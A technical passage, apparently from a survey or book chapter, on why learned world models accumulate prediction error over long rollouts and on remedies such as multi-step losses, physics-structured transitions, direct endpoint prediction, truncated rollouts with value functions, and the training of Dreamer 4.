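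Sampling during training also causes a problem. Suppose an object always moves left twice or right twice, with equal probability. If the model samples "right" for the first move but the recording shows left twice, training pushes the model to predict left after right. Over many sequences, the recorded second move is left half the time, whatever the model sampled first. The model therefore minimizes the loss by predicting 50% for each direction, and it unlearns the link between the two moves.

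A deterministic model avoids this problem because it never picks one side, and its blurred frame can show both. M in the 2018 agent samples one side when it runs on its own output, so training it on its own samples against recorded futures would cause this problem. Adding noise to real inputs is a milder way to prepare a model for imperfect ones. V's sampling added such noise to M's inputs, and the later agent Dreamer 4 adds it to its context frames.

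### Latent overshooting

In the RSSM and similar latent-variable models, the KL term compares the posterior with a prior that predicts only one step ahead, so the random part of the transition is trained only on one-step predictions. If those were perfect, long predictions would be too. But a network of limited size can't predict perfectly, and the parameters that give the best one-step predictions may not give the best predictions over many steps.

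Hafner and colleagues designed latent overshooting to train predictions at every distance up to D. It maximises

Σₜ { E[ ln p(o(t) | z(t)) ] − (1/D) Σ_d β_d E[ KL( q(z(t)) ‖ p(z(t) | ẑ(t−1)) ) ] }, with d from 1 to D.

Here q(z(t)) is the posterior at time t, and ẑ(t−1) is the result of running the transition for d−1 steps from the posterior at time t−d, without any pictures. For d = 1 this is the ordinary bound. For larger d, the term compares a prediction made d steps earlier with what the encoder infers once the picture arrives. The weights β_d set how much each distance counts. For d above 1, training holds the posterior fixed, so that predictions move towards the encoder's output and not the reverse. All the extra comparisons are in latent space, so the model doesn't have to decode any extra pictures, which would take a lot of computation.

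The new objective substantially improved an agent whose model had a recurrent encoder and a recurrent decoder, with a sequence of random variables between them. It also helped several other designs. But it slightly reduced the performance of the RSSM, and the final PlaNet agent does not use it.

One likely reason is that the RSSM already gets some long-range training. Its deterministic part h runs through the whole 50-step training sequence, so the error in a late image can change how the network learns to process an early one. The objective may also do some harm because it has the same flaw as scheduled sampling. If the object goes right in the sample ẑ(t−1) but left in the image, the KL term penalises the model for staying consistent with its own sample.

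PlaNet's model predicted well over long horizons without the extra terms. Hafner and colleagues describe its open-loop predictions for the simulated cheetah as accurate to the pixel for 50 steps. This illustrates Lambert and colleagues' point that accuracy depends on the system being predicted, since the same kind of model would be unlikely to predict 50 steps of Ms. Pac-Man as well.

### How to weight near and distant errors

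A multi-step loss adds up the errors at several distances, which raises the question of how much each should count. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, studied the loss

L = Σⱼ αⱼ ‖ŝ(t+j) − s(t+j)‖², with j from 1 to h,

where αⱼ is proportional to β^j. If β is below 1, nearer predictions count for more. As in Chiappa and colleagues' method, the gradient passes back through the whole chain of predictions.

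They use a one-number system to show why such a loss can help when observations are noisy. Let s(t+1) = θ s(t), and let each observation of a later state contain noise with variance σ². Estimating θ from one step gives a variance of σ²/s(t)². The two-step prediction, θ² s(t), is 2θ times as sensitive to small changes in θ, so estimating θ from it gives a variance of about σ²/(4θ² s(t)²). At θ = 0.8 this is 39% of the one-step variance. For θ below 0.5 the two-step estimate has the higher variance, because too little of the starting state is left after two steps. Using only the two-step error also biased the estimate, but weighting both errors equally reduced the variance without a noticeable bias.

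Benechehab and colleagues trained neural networks on eight datasets from three simulated control tasks, with noise of up to 5% of each variable's range. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and averaged the score over horizons of 1 to 50 steps. With noisy observations, the multi-step loss improved this score on most datasets, often by more when there was more noise.

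The best weights put little emphasis on distant steps. For the ten-step loss, the best β averaged between 0.46 and 0.55. At β = 0.5, the first three steps receive 88% of the total weight, so the ten-step loss behaves much like a three-step loss.

Better prediction hardly improved control. On a task of swinging up a pole, an agent with a one-step model scored close to 700. Training the model with a two-step or four-step loss raised the score slightly, but a ten-step loss did not. Multi-step training ought to help when there is noise, but with 1% noise every agent did much worse, and the models with the best prediction scores brought no improvement. A ten-step loss with weights chosen to maximize the agent's score rather than R² did marginally better.

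Zhao and colleagues found larger effects in a model that predicts latent vectors from images. They derive the weights from the basic error bound, dividing the squared error after k steps by the square of the bound for k steps so that every distance contributes equally to the worst case. When L is above 1, these weights eventually shrink exponentially with distance, so Zhao and colleagues use weights proportional to e^(−αk) and tune α for each task.

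In one test on the two-room task, the agent had to reach a goal 100 environment steps away. The planner and the rest of the method stayed the same, and only the length of the training rollouts changed:

| Steps in each training rollout | Position error after 10 predicted steps, in pixels | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 32% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 69% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 37% |

Five-step rollouts worked far better than one-step rollouts, but ten-step rollouts were hardly better than one-step. With five-step rollouts, exponential weights led to 69% success, linearly decreasing weights to 62% and equal weights to 54%. These percentages are averages over three sets of 200 goals, enough to rule out luck in the choice of goals. But the three repetitions varied only the goals and the planner's search, not the training of the model, so some of the differences could come from a good or bad training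 run.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the released code for *Predictive but Not Plannable* gives more weight to errors in more distant predictions by default. Benechehab and colleagues tried both increasing and decreasing weights with the same network and datasets. The best β, averaged over the datasets, was below 1 in 21 of the 24 combinations of loss length and noise level, which favours decreasing weights.

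### Building physics into the transition

Instead of changing the loss, one can restrict what the transition is able to do. In classical mechanics, an energy function called the Hamiltonian determines how a frictionless system moves. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models*, convert each latent vector into a list of positions q and a list of momenta p, and learn the function

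H(q, p) = ½ pᵀ M⁻¹(q) p + V(q).

The first term is kinetic energy, with learned masses M, and V is potential energy. The lists then change according to

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − γ(p) p,

where the last term is learned friction. A further network turns the result back into an ordinary latent vector for the decoder. (Chen and colleagues' general equation also has terms for the robot's action and for contact forces, but the update rule they describe for the model leaves these out.)

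Without friction, these equations keep the energy H constant, but a computer solves them in finite steps, and the order of the updates affects how well the energy is conserved. For a weight on a spring with H = ½(q² + p²) and a time step of 0.1, computing both updates from the old values multiplies the energy by 1.01 at each step, or by 2.7 over 100 steps. Chen and colleagues update the momentum first, then use the new momentum to update the position. For the spring, this keeps the energy within about 11% of its starting value however long the rollout is.

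A model can predict a system's energy correctly and still get its path wrong. A frictionless double pendulum conserves energy but is chaotic, so even a perfect Hamiltonian model's predictions would diverge from the real pendulum's motion.

Chen and colleagues first tested their transition in simulated videos of moving objects. These are the errors 60 frames ahead:

| Frames in each training rollout | Transition | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
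|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ordinary | 62.3 | 95.3 |
| 10 | Hamiltonian | 53.0 | 82.6 |
| 30 | ordinary | 44.6 | 102.6 |
| 30 | Hamiltonian | 38.9 | 94.6 |

The Hamiltonian transition lowered both errors at both training lengths. Training on longer rollouts reduced the squared error even more, but it raised the absolute error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the longer training rollouts probably removed some large errors and added many small ones. That would fit the loss of sharpness in the Atari experiments.

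Thirty frames ahead, the Hamiltonian model placed objects about as accurately as the ordinary model, with a position error of 6.212 compared with 6.217. Its acceleration error was 16% lower, so the objects moved more naturally. Chen and colleagues also calculated the energy of the objects in the generated videos. In their plots, the energy stays close to the true value with the Hamiltonian transition but drifts and oscillates without it.

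The evidence from robot tasks is weaker. Chen and colleagues put their transition into Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B, a video model from Nvidia, and used it to control a simulated robot arm. Average success on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 97.8%, which left little room for improvement, to 98.7%. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 kitchen tasks, it rose from 66.7% to 68.5%. When the published results for each task are grouped by random seed, success went from 66.6% to 65.8% with one seed, 67.8% to 68.6% with another, and 65.7% to 71.2% with the last. Nearly all of the gain comes from a single seed, so it may well be chance.

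### Forgetting

A prediction can also fail because the model has lost information from an earlier step. If an agent passes a sign and needs its message 200 steps later, a model that has lost the message will fail even if it receives a real picture at every step, which keeps errors from accumulating. More accurate one-step predictions won't necessarily fix this, because the sign may not affect any of the pictures in between.

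Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, attribute such failures to the recurrent networks in most world models, whose gradients vanish over long sequences. They replaced the recurrent network of the third Dreamer with state-space layers, which update their memory x by a linear rule:

x(n) = A x(n−1) + B u(n)

y(n) = C x(n) + D u(n).

The input u comes from the latent vector and the action, and the output y goes to the next layer. In a simplified case where A multiplies one entry of the memory by 0.9 at each step, less than a billionth of a signal remains after 200 steps. With a factor of 0.999, 82% remains. The gradient shrinks by the same factors as it passes back through the steps. State-space layers start training with an A designed to preserve history, and in other sequence tasks they have captured dependencies across 16,000 steps.

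Because the rule is linear, a computer can process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel. To make this possible, Samsami and colleagues had to remove the memory from the encoder's input, so that each z(t) depends only on the current picture. Dreamer performed no worse with this change, and the new agent ran up to nine times as fast as Dreamer.

The agent set new records on two collections of memory tasks, BSuite and POPGym. It also did better than people in Memory Maze, a 3D maze that requires very long memory. On Atari games and standard control tasks, it was about as good as Dreamer. These results support treating memory as a separate cause of failure, because better memory helped mainly on the tasks that required it. However, the tests measured only the agent's overall performance, and the new layers may also have helped it learn which early actions led to later rewards.

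Learning also depended on which part of the model the policy read. In tasks that require memory, learning could break down when the policy read the layers' output y, but it worked when the policy read the memory x. Supplying both did not help, because the distribution of these values kept shifting while the model trained.

Longer memory also preserves mistakes. An entry that keeps 82% of a true fact after 200 steps also keeps 82% of an error. Some of the training methods above reduce drift, but none was tested on whether the model retains information from much earlier steps. Chiappa and colleagues checked this informally in 3D mazes. When a person turned in a full circle inside the model, the same walls reappeared, but the ends of long corridors did not stay consistent.

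### What open-loop error leaves out

Open-loop error is the distance between a predicted future and the recorded one under the same actions. When it is measured over pixels, small objects barely affect it, a weakness it shares with V's reconstruction error. In Breakout, the ball covers a few of the 33,600 pixels in a frame. A model trained on predictions alone had as low a long-range error in this game as models trained with the mixed schedules, but it failed to draw the ball. Chiappa and colleagues call the error misleading for Breakout.

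Errors between latent vectors have no fixed scale. Halving every latent vector cuts the squared error to a quarter without making any prediction better. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a penalty that made summaries of action sequences easier to search raised success from 81% to 93.5%, even though latent error rose at both one and six steps.

A more meaningful method is to freeze the model and train a small readout that recovers a physical quantity, such as the agent's position, from the predicted latent vectors. The pixel errors in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of rollout lengths come from such a readout. Hafner and colleagues did the same with PlaNet and could recover positions, velocities and rewards from open-loop predictions beyond the 12 steps the planner uses.

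Even an error in the right units matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose a planner compares two plans that would really end at distances c₁ and c₂ from the goal, with c₁ smaller, and that the model misplaces the two endpoints by at most ε₁ and ε₂. Zhao and colleagues prove that the planner ranks the plans correctly whenever

c₂ − c₁ > ε₁ + ε₂.

If the true distances for two plans are 3 and 5, errors of 0.9 in each endpoint cannot reverse their order, but much smaller errors can if the distances are 3 and 3.1. Larger errors do not always reverse the order, because an error that shifts both plans in the same way may leave it unchanged. Prediction error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the plans' true distances are.

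A long horizon also makes it harder to search for good actions. When Hafner and colleagues planned for the running cheetah in the true simulator, where predictions contain no error, a horizon of six steps was too short, about eight was best, and much longer ones did worse because there were too many action sequences to search. Running the same planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model shows how much of a long-range failure comes from the search and how much from the model.

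## Experiments on predicting many steps at once and on limiting rollouts

The methods described so far are meant to make each prediction in a long chain more accurate. Two other approaches shorten the chain. A model can predict a distant moment directly, skipping the steps in between, or a program can stop the rollout early and use a learned estimate for everything after that.

### Jumping to the endpoint

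The Direct Prediction World Model (DPWM), from Li and colleagues, takes the current observation and a list of K actions, and predicts the observation K steps later in one pass. An encoder turns the observation into a latent vector, and a transformer turns the actions, however many there are, into a vector of 256 numbers. A third network computes the endpoint from these two vectors. Training draws K at random, up to 100, and minimises the squared error at the endpoint.

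The model never receives its own output, so the powers of L in the basic error bound don't apply to it. The gradient also passes through the same number of layers for any K, which avoids the long products of Jacobians. Li and colleagues stress that this only moves the difficulty, because the joint effect of K actions can be harder to learn than the effect of one. For example, one step of the chaotic logistic map is a curve with a single peak, which a network can easily learn. But 20 steps together make a curve with 2¹⁹, or 524,288, peaks, which a network has no realistic chance of learning.

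Li and colleagues tested DPWM on simulated bodies, using their physical state instead of images. They compared it with ADM, a recurrent model that in its published form trains on at most three steps, and MoSim, which builds in the mechanics of rigid bodies and predicts one step at a time. Both have to chain their predictions to reach a distant endpoint. The "expert" data come from a trained agent, with short bursts of random actions mixed in. These are some of the squared errors at the endpoint:

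| Task | Actions | Steps | DPWM | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | expert | 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Cheetah | expert | 100 | 0.45 | 25.6 | 11.0 |
| Cheetah | random | 100 | 0.19 | 1.72 | 0.32 |
| Cheetah | random | 200 | 0.51 | 1.79 | 0.32 |
| Hopper | expert | 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | random | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Walker | expert | 100 | 3.7 | 55.8 | 33.8 |
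| Walker | expert | 200 | 18.9 | 44.1 | diverged |
| Walker | random | 100 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 15.4 |

DPWM has by far the lowest error at 100 steps on expert data, but at one step on the hopper its error is higher than MoSim's, and 35 times as high when the actions are random. Its error can also rise quickly beyond the 100 steps it was trained on, and on the walker it increases fivefold.

The results on expert data may overstate how accurate DPWM would be in planning. An expert chooses each action after seeing the state, so the last few actions in a recording contain clues about the final position of the legs. DPWM receives the whole sequence of actions and can use those clues, but actions made up by a planner contain none. On the cheetah, MoSim's error at 100 steps is 25 times DPWM's with expert actions but only 1.7 times with random ones. On the walker, DPWM's lead is at least as large with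 random actions as with expert ones, so these clues cannot explain its whole advantage.

The most informative test separates the effect of the training objective from that of the architecture. Li and colleagues retrained the recurrent ADM on horizons of up to 100 steps, using expert data from a walking humanoid. With all variables rescaled, ADM's error at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to DPWM's 0.27. Training on distant endpoints therefore accounted for nearly all of DPWM's advantage over the published ADM on this task, which agrees with what Chiappa and colleagues found on Atari games. However, retraining made ADM less accurate at short range, raising its one-step error from 0.14 to 0.34. DPWM's one-step error was 0.27, about the same as its error at 100 steps.

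A training horizon of 50 steps was too short, since errors grew sharply beyond it. Training with a horizon of 400 steps made predictions over very short horizons worse, but a cheetah model trained on expert data became better at predicting the effects of random actions.

Li and colleagues tested image prediction on the game Pong. DPWM's pixel error was 13% lower than that of the retrained ADM at 100 steps and 19% lower at 200. Both errors hardly changed between 16 and 400 steps. DPWM's error at 100 steps is equivalent to about 15 completely wrong pixels out of 25,600, so a misplaced ball could easily go unnoticed in this measure. The recorded actions give especially strong clues here, because the player moves its paddle to follow the ball. The later actions largely reveal which way the ball is moving, which a single starting frame doesn't show.

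To produce a whole trajectory, DPWM predicts the state after one action, after two, and so on, each time from the same starting observation. Nothing ensures that these predictions are consistent with one another. Li and colleagues formulate the model for deterministic environments. If chance affected the outcome, its squared-error loss would lead it to predict an average of the possible outcomes. They have not yet tested it for planning or for training a policy.

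### Jumps of several lengths

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, combine jumps with rollouts. Their model follows LeWM, which predicts latent vectors without reconstructing images, but its predictor takes one to five blocks of actions and predicts the latent vector after the last block. A block covers five environment steps, so one jump spans up to 25. Training starts with single blocks and allows longer sequences in stages. A planner with a 25-step horizon can then use jumps of equal length, use jumps of random length, or favour long jumps at the start and short ones near the end.

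Across three tasks and four goal distances, average success rose from 48% for LeWM to 61%, a gain of 13 percentage points that Du and colleagues call a 13% improvement. The 61% figure uses the best of five planning schemes for each task and distance, which can be identified only by testing them all. The best single scheme averaged 57%, a gain of 9 points. All the success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 test runs and that rates near 50% have a standard error of about 7 points. Taking the highest of five such rates can add several points even if all the schemes are equally good.

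The largest gain was in the two-room task, where success at reaching goals 100 steps away rose from 36% to 68%. But the planner looks only 25 steps ahead, however far away the goal is, and the agent can take only 50 actions, even if the recorded agent needed 100 to reach the goal. These limits may be why the best scheme succeeded in only 12% of the longest block-pushing tests, where the recordings come from an expert who probably wasted few steps.

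Du and colleagues do not report how their model performs with single-block jumps. That test would show whether the gain comes from making fewer predictions in a row or from a better-trained encoder and predictor.

### Generating a whole trajectory

The diffusion models described earlier produce one state or image at a time. A diffusion model can also start with an entire sequence of noise and remove the noise from all the steps together, so an early state can still change to fit a later one. *Diffusion World Model* (2024) does this for sequences of states and rewards. Its training examples are segments of recorded trajectories, as Ding explains in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

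This model can represent several possible futures and keep each one consistent from step to step. However, its only inputs are the current state, one action and a target return, which is the total reward the future should bring. Because it isn't given the later actions, it predicts how the recorded agents might have continued, which can differ from what a new policy would do. The target return can also make predictions misleading when outcomes depend on chance. If a program requested a long survival time in Doom, the model could generate a game in which the monsters happen to miss.

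### A value function beyond the cut

A program that stops a rollout after H steps still has to account for later rewards. A value function V(s), usually a neural network, estimates the discounted sum of all rewards from state s onwards. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined estimate as

V̂_H(s) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γ^(H−1) r(H−1) + γ^H V(s(H)) ],

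where the rewards and the last state s(H) come from a rollout of the model.

V can learn from single transitions. If a step leads from s to s′ with reward r, training moves V(s) towards r + γ V(s′). Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate is used in the target for another. Over many such updates, rewards from hundreds of steps ahead gradually affect V(s), though no model has predicted the states in between.

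The longer the rollout, the less the estimate depends on V. At γ = 0.99, V has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. If V is wrong by 10, the estimate is off by 9.5, 3.7 or 0.07 respectively, in addition to any error from the model.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) used very short rollouts in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their agent, MBPO, picks states at random from its real experience and runs the model for k steps from each, using the current policy. These rollouts supply training data for the policy and the value function. Sutton's Dyna corresponds to k = 1.

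Janner and colleagues first tried to derive the best rollout length k from an error bound. Let ε_π measure how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's error on that data. Leaving out a common factor, each additional model step lowers the bound by at most ε_π/(1 − γ), because the rollout follows the old policy less, but raises it by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore always lowest at k = 0, which means not using the model.

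The 2ε_π in that per-step penalty is a worst-case allowance for the model's error under a new policy. Janner and colleagues measured this error and found that, with more training data, it rose more slowly as the policy changed. If the penalty is instead based on the error under the new policy, ε_m′, it is only ε_m′/(1 − γ) per step, and using the model helps whenever ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. At γ = 0.99, the best k is 69 if ε_m′ is half of ε_π, and 11 if it is 90% of ε_π.

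In the MBPO experiments, short rollouts worked best. On the hopper, the best schedule increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, and a constant k = 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but the policy learned less well from them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. MBPO trains its policy with an algorithm called SAC. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC without a model did after 3 million.

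MBPO also updates its policy more often per real step than SAC normally does. When Janner and colleagues updated SAC about as often, it still learned more slowly than MBPO, so the model's data helped. They found little sign of model exploitation on the hopper, where the policy's scores in the model and in the real environment were closely correlated.

### Letting the expected error set the length

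A model can be accurate in one place and useless in another. Xiao and colleagues therefore train a network to predict how much model error will accumulate from each state. It learns in the same way as a value function, except that the "reward" at each step is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. Their agent then averages V̂_H over several values of H, with weights proportional to exp(−error/τ), so that lengths with a large expected error hardly count. (Here τ only controls how sharply the weights fall.)

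One experiment used a grid of four rooms and a model that was correct in three of them but predicted random positions in the fourth. An agent with a fixed horizon of five steps failed to learn. An agent that adapted its horizon made almost no use of the model in the fourth room, and it learned faster than an agent without a model.

The adaptive horizon was less successful in continuous control tasks where the model had to learn at the same time as the policy. It brought no improvement until Xiao and colleagues trained the model only on the half of each batch with the lowest estimated error, at the expense of predicting the more difficult transitions. A single step was the best fixed horizon in every one of these tasks.

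*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) also adapts the length of its branches, ending each one before it leaves a restricted set of states. The paper proves that if a policy's score on the model's branches improves by more than a certain margin, its score on such branches in the real environment improves too.

### Errors caused by stopping early

Short rollouts can ruin learning even if the model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The researchers replaced the learned model in a leading method with the true simulator. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the walker's score with medium-quality data fell from 87.7 to 7.2, and the hopper's score with a mixture of medium and expert data fell from 112.6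 to 6.1. The cheetah's scores changed much less.

Suppose that every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps, and that state D is at least five steps away from all recorded states. D can then appear only at the end of a rollout. Training uses D's estimated value, V(D), as a target for the state before it but never updates V(D) directly, because no rollout continues from D. If V(D) is much too high, the policy learns to head for D and the value estimates of other states rise too, but training does not correct the error.

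Sims and colleagues confirmed this with a point that moves on a plane according to exactly known rules. Learning collapsed when they cut the 30-step task into 10-step rollouts, but succeeded once they supplied correct values for the states at the edge, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

Earlier offline methods avoided the collapse unintentionally, by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever an ensemble of models disagrees. The models disagree mostly far from the recordings, where the edge states also tend to be. With the true simulator there is no disagreement, and so no penalty. Sims and colleagues instead train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. With the true simulator, their method scored 101.2 and 107.2 on the two datasets above.

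MBPO is probably less vulnerable because it keeps collecting real data. If its policy heads for an overrated state, the agent soon reaches that state and learns its actual value.

### Long rollouts with an uncertainty cutoff

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) responds to the same weakness with long rollouts, which give V little weight. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and uses one of them throughout each rollout. The rollout stops when the models disagree more than they do on any recorded state and action, or when the episode ends. NEUBAY sets no other limit on length and does not penalize uncertainty. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps.

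Ni and colleagues also tried stricter cutoffs, set so that a certain share of the recorded data fell below them. These are the average scores on 12 walking and running datasets:

| Recorded data below the cutoff | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

In states like the recorded ones, a rollout would meet the 90% cutoff about once every ten steps. This setting gave the worst results, even though it looks like the most careful one. The short rollouts led to values that were far too high. The finding supports Sims and colleagues' account for learned models as well as perfect ones.

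This result is compatible with the failure of MBPO's 500-step rollouts, because those rollouts had a fixed length and continued even where the model was unreliable. Ni and colleagues also normalise the features inside each model, which limits how far one step can move the predicted state. Without this normalisation, predictions for the cheetah began to diverge after about ten steps. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowered the average score from 80.1 to 65.9.

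NEUBAY is competitive but not the best overall. The strongest rival averaged 83.6 on the same datasets, and on a set of maze tasks NEUBAY scored 28.8 while the best model-based method scored 64.9. NEUBAY tends to do worse when the recordings cover only a narrow range of behaviour. On one such hopper dataset it scored 54.2, and adding an uncertainty penalty raised this to 105.8. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common in the field, but an agent that had only recordings could not do it.

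### What each approach gives up

In the Doom task from 2018, an agent has to see the fireballs before it can choose how to dodge them, but DPWM takes the actions as input before it predicts anything. A program could work around this by predicting one step, choosing an action, adding it to the list, and predicting again from the first picture. The transformer would process the whole list again at each step, which adds up to about 2.2 million actions over a game of 2,100 steps. The predicted fireballs would also be blurred averages, and one that appeared in one picture might be missing from the next.

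An agent that plans in variable-length jumps cannot react during a jump. If it commits to 25 steps at a time, it cannot avoid a fireball that forms after the third, and a model that predicts only the endpoint could miss the agent's death along the way. Whole-trajectory diffusion could show the same fireball from start to finish, but the simulated agent would move like the randomly acting players in the recordings.

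With short branches, the agent can react at every step and M never has to run for long. But the 2018 evolutionary search compares total scores from complete games, so scoring a branch would require a value function. That function would have to learn from games that last 210 steps on average, and it could be badly wrong about the furthest states the branches reach.

If the models in the ensemble disagreed when the controller made fireballs vanish, an uncertainty cutoff might have ended those rollouts. But it would also tend to end rollouts in which the agent survived much longer than in any recording, and a good controller has to learn from those.

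## What large recent systems show

Researchers tried most of the remedies above on small simulated tasks. The 2018 division of labour has since worked at about a thousand times the size. One network compresses the picture, another predicts what comes next, and a policy learns inside the predictions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used this approach to build Dreamer 4, an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks, build with them and craft tools.

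### From V, M and C to Dreamer 4

| Part | Doom agent, 2018 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | V, a variational autoencoder: 64 numbers per picture | Tokenizer with 400 million parameters: 8,192 numbers per picture |
| Prediction | M, a recurrent network with 1.7 million parameters | Transformer with 1.6 billion parameters |
| Memory | Hidden state and cell vector | The last 192 frames and actions |
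| Chance | Five Gaussians for each latent number | Flow matching over the whole latent vector |
| Policy | C, linear, found by evolutionary search | Small network, trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning |
| Data | 10,000 games of random play | 2,541 hours of human play |

The tokenizer serves the same function as V. It divides each picture into 960 patches. During training, a random share of them, up to 90%, are removed, and the network reconstructs the whole picture from the rest. Hafner and colleagues found that this made the generated videos more spatially consistent. As in 2018, the tokenizer finishes training before the predictor starts, whereas earlier Dreamers trained both together.

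In Dreamer 4, a transformer replaces the recurrent network. It takes as input the latent vectors and actions of the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, whereas M compressed the past into a hidden state. M's memory of an event could fade gradually, but in Dreamer 4 a frame stays fully available until it drops out of this window, so a sign that the agent passed 200 frames ago would no longer be in the input.

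Flow matching replaces the Gaussian mixtures. It generates all 8,192 numbers together, so numbers that depend on the same event can be consistent, which M's separate mixtures could not ensure. However, flow models are slow because they usually need dozens of small steps per picture. A single large step yields only an average of the possible outcomes.

Dreamer 4 needs only four steps per frame because it uses a method called shortcut training. The network receives the step size as an extra input. It learns the smallest steps by ordinary flow matching. For a larger step, its target is the point that two steps of half the size would reach. In the earlier coin-toss example, small steps from a starting noise of 0.3 always end at +1. A large step from 0.3 therefore has one fixed target, and squared error no longer pulls the prediction towards the average.

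The policy is a small network that reads the transformer's output, much as C read h. It first learns to imitate the recorded players. At the same time, another small network learns to predict rewards, which mark the completion of tasks such as mining a log. The transformer is then frozen, and the policy improves by reinforcement learning on rollouts the model generates from recorded situations. A value network estimates the rewards beyond the end of each rollout.

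Several details of this training should make the model harder to exploit, although the paper gives other reasons for some of them. Training penalises the policy for departing from the imitated behaviour. The policy's updates depend only on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, so a large overestimate of reward affects them no more than a small one. The predictor has no access to the agent's current task, because otherwise it could learn to predict diamonds whenever the task is to find them. Half of the training sequences show a player completing one of the tasks, but the prediction loss excludes these because they would make the model too optimistic.

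### Keeping generated frames from drifting

Dreamer 4's predictor learns from recorded frames, as M did, but with noise added. In a method called diffusion forcing, training mixes noise into the frames as flow matching does, but gives each frame its own noise level σ(t):

z̃(t) = (1 − σ(t)) z(t) + σ(t) ε(t),

where ε(t) is Gaussian noise. The network receives the noisy frames and their noise levels and has to recover the clean ones. Each frame is both a prediction task and part of the context for later frames, so the network learns to predict from imperfect histories. It still never trains on its own predictions.

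When the model runs on its own output, the program adds a little noise to the past frames. (The paper gives their "signal level" as 0.1, which in its notation would mean 90% noise, but it describes the corruption as slight, so the intended amount is presumably 10%.) If a generated latent number is off by 0.02, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 mostly hides the error, and the input resembles the training inputs. The noise helps less when every frame in the context contains the same error, because the network can average out the noise over many frames but not the error.

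Dreamer 4 also predicts clean latents directly. The direction that ordinary flow matching predicts, ε − z, contains the noise itself. Hafner and colleagues suspect that such jagged targets cause subtle errors that accumulate from frame to frame. One can convert a predicted clean latent ẑ into a direction, (z̃ − ẑ)/σ, and the squared error of that direction is

‖ẑ − z‖² / σ².

A loss on directions therefore weights the same error 100 times as heavily at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1, whereas a loss on clean latents weights it equally at both.

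Hafner and colleagues started from a plain diffusion-forcing model and added changes one by one to find out which mattered. They trained each version for 48 hours, generated 1,024 videos of 20 seconds, and computed the Fréchet video distance (FVD). This measure uses a pretrained network to extract features from real and generated clips, then compares the two distributions of features (lower is better).

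| Change, added to those above it | FVD | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 64 steps per frame | 306 | 0.8 |
| 4 steps per frame | 875 | 9.1 |
| Shortcut training | 329 | 9.1 |
| Network outputs clean latents | 326 | 9.1 |
| Loss computed on clean latents | 151 | 9.1 |
| More weight on less noisy frames | 102 | 9.1 |
| Short and long training sequences mixed | 80 | 9.1 |
| Cheaper attention, extra tokens | 91 | 28.9 |
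| 256 tokens per picture instead of 64 | 57 | 21.4 |

Changing only what the network outputs made almost no difference. The large drop came from computing the loss on clean latents, which changes how much each error counts. This fits the formula above better than it fits the idea that jagged outputs are to blame. When Hafner and colleagues put direction prediction and its loss back into the finished design, FVD rose from 57 to 124, so the choice still matters with the other changes in place.

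Some of the other gains may come from more training rather than better design. Mixing short and long sequences made each training step about 6.5 times as fast, so that version completed many more steps in its 48 hours.

As used here, FVD also barely measures consistency over longer periods. Hafner and colleagues cut the videos into pieces of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, before comparing them with real ones. The score therefore reflects whether a moment late in the video still looks like Minecraft, and a house that changes shape over ten seconds would hardly affect it.

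The evidence for adding noise to the context frames comes from GameNGen, a neural simulator of Doom that Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*. They trained one version with this noise and one without, then ran both for 64 frames on their own output. Picture quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames in the version trained without noise, but not in the other. Most of the benefit comes from the noise added in training, because the pictures were much better even when the program added none during play.

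The two versions differed only in the noise, so the comparison is unusually clear evidence that, at least in this simulator, the pictures degraded because training had supplied only perfect inputs. Even with the noise, the generated game often diverged from the recorded one after a few steps, mostly because small differences in the player's speed added up.

### Acting inside Dreamer 4

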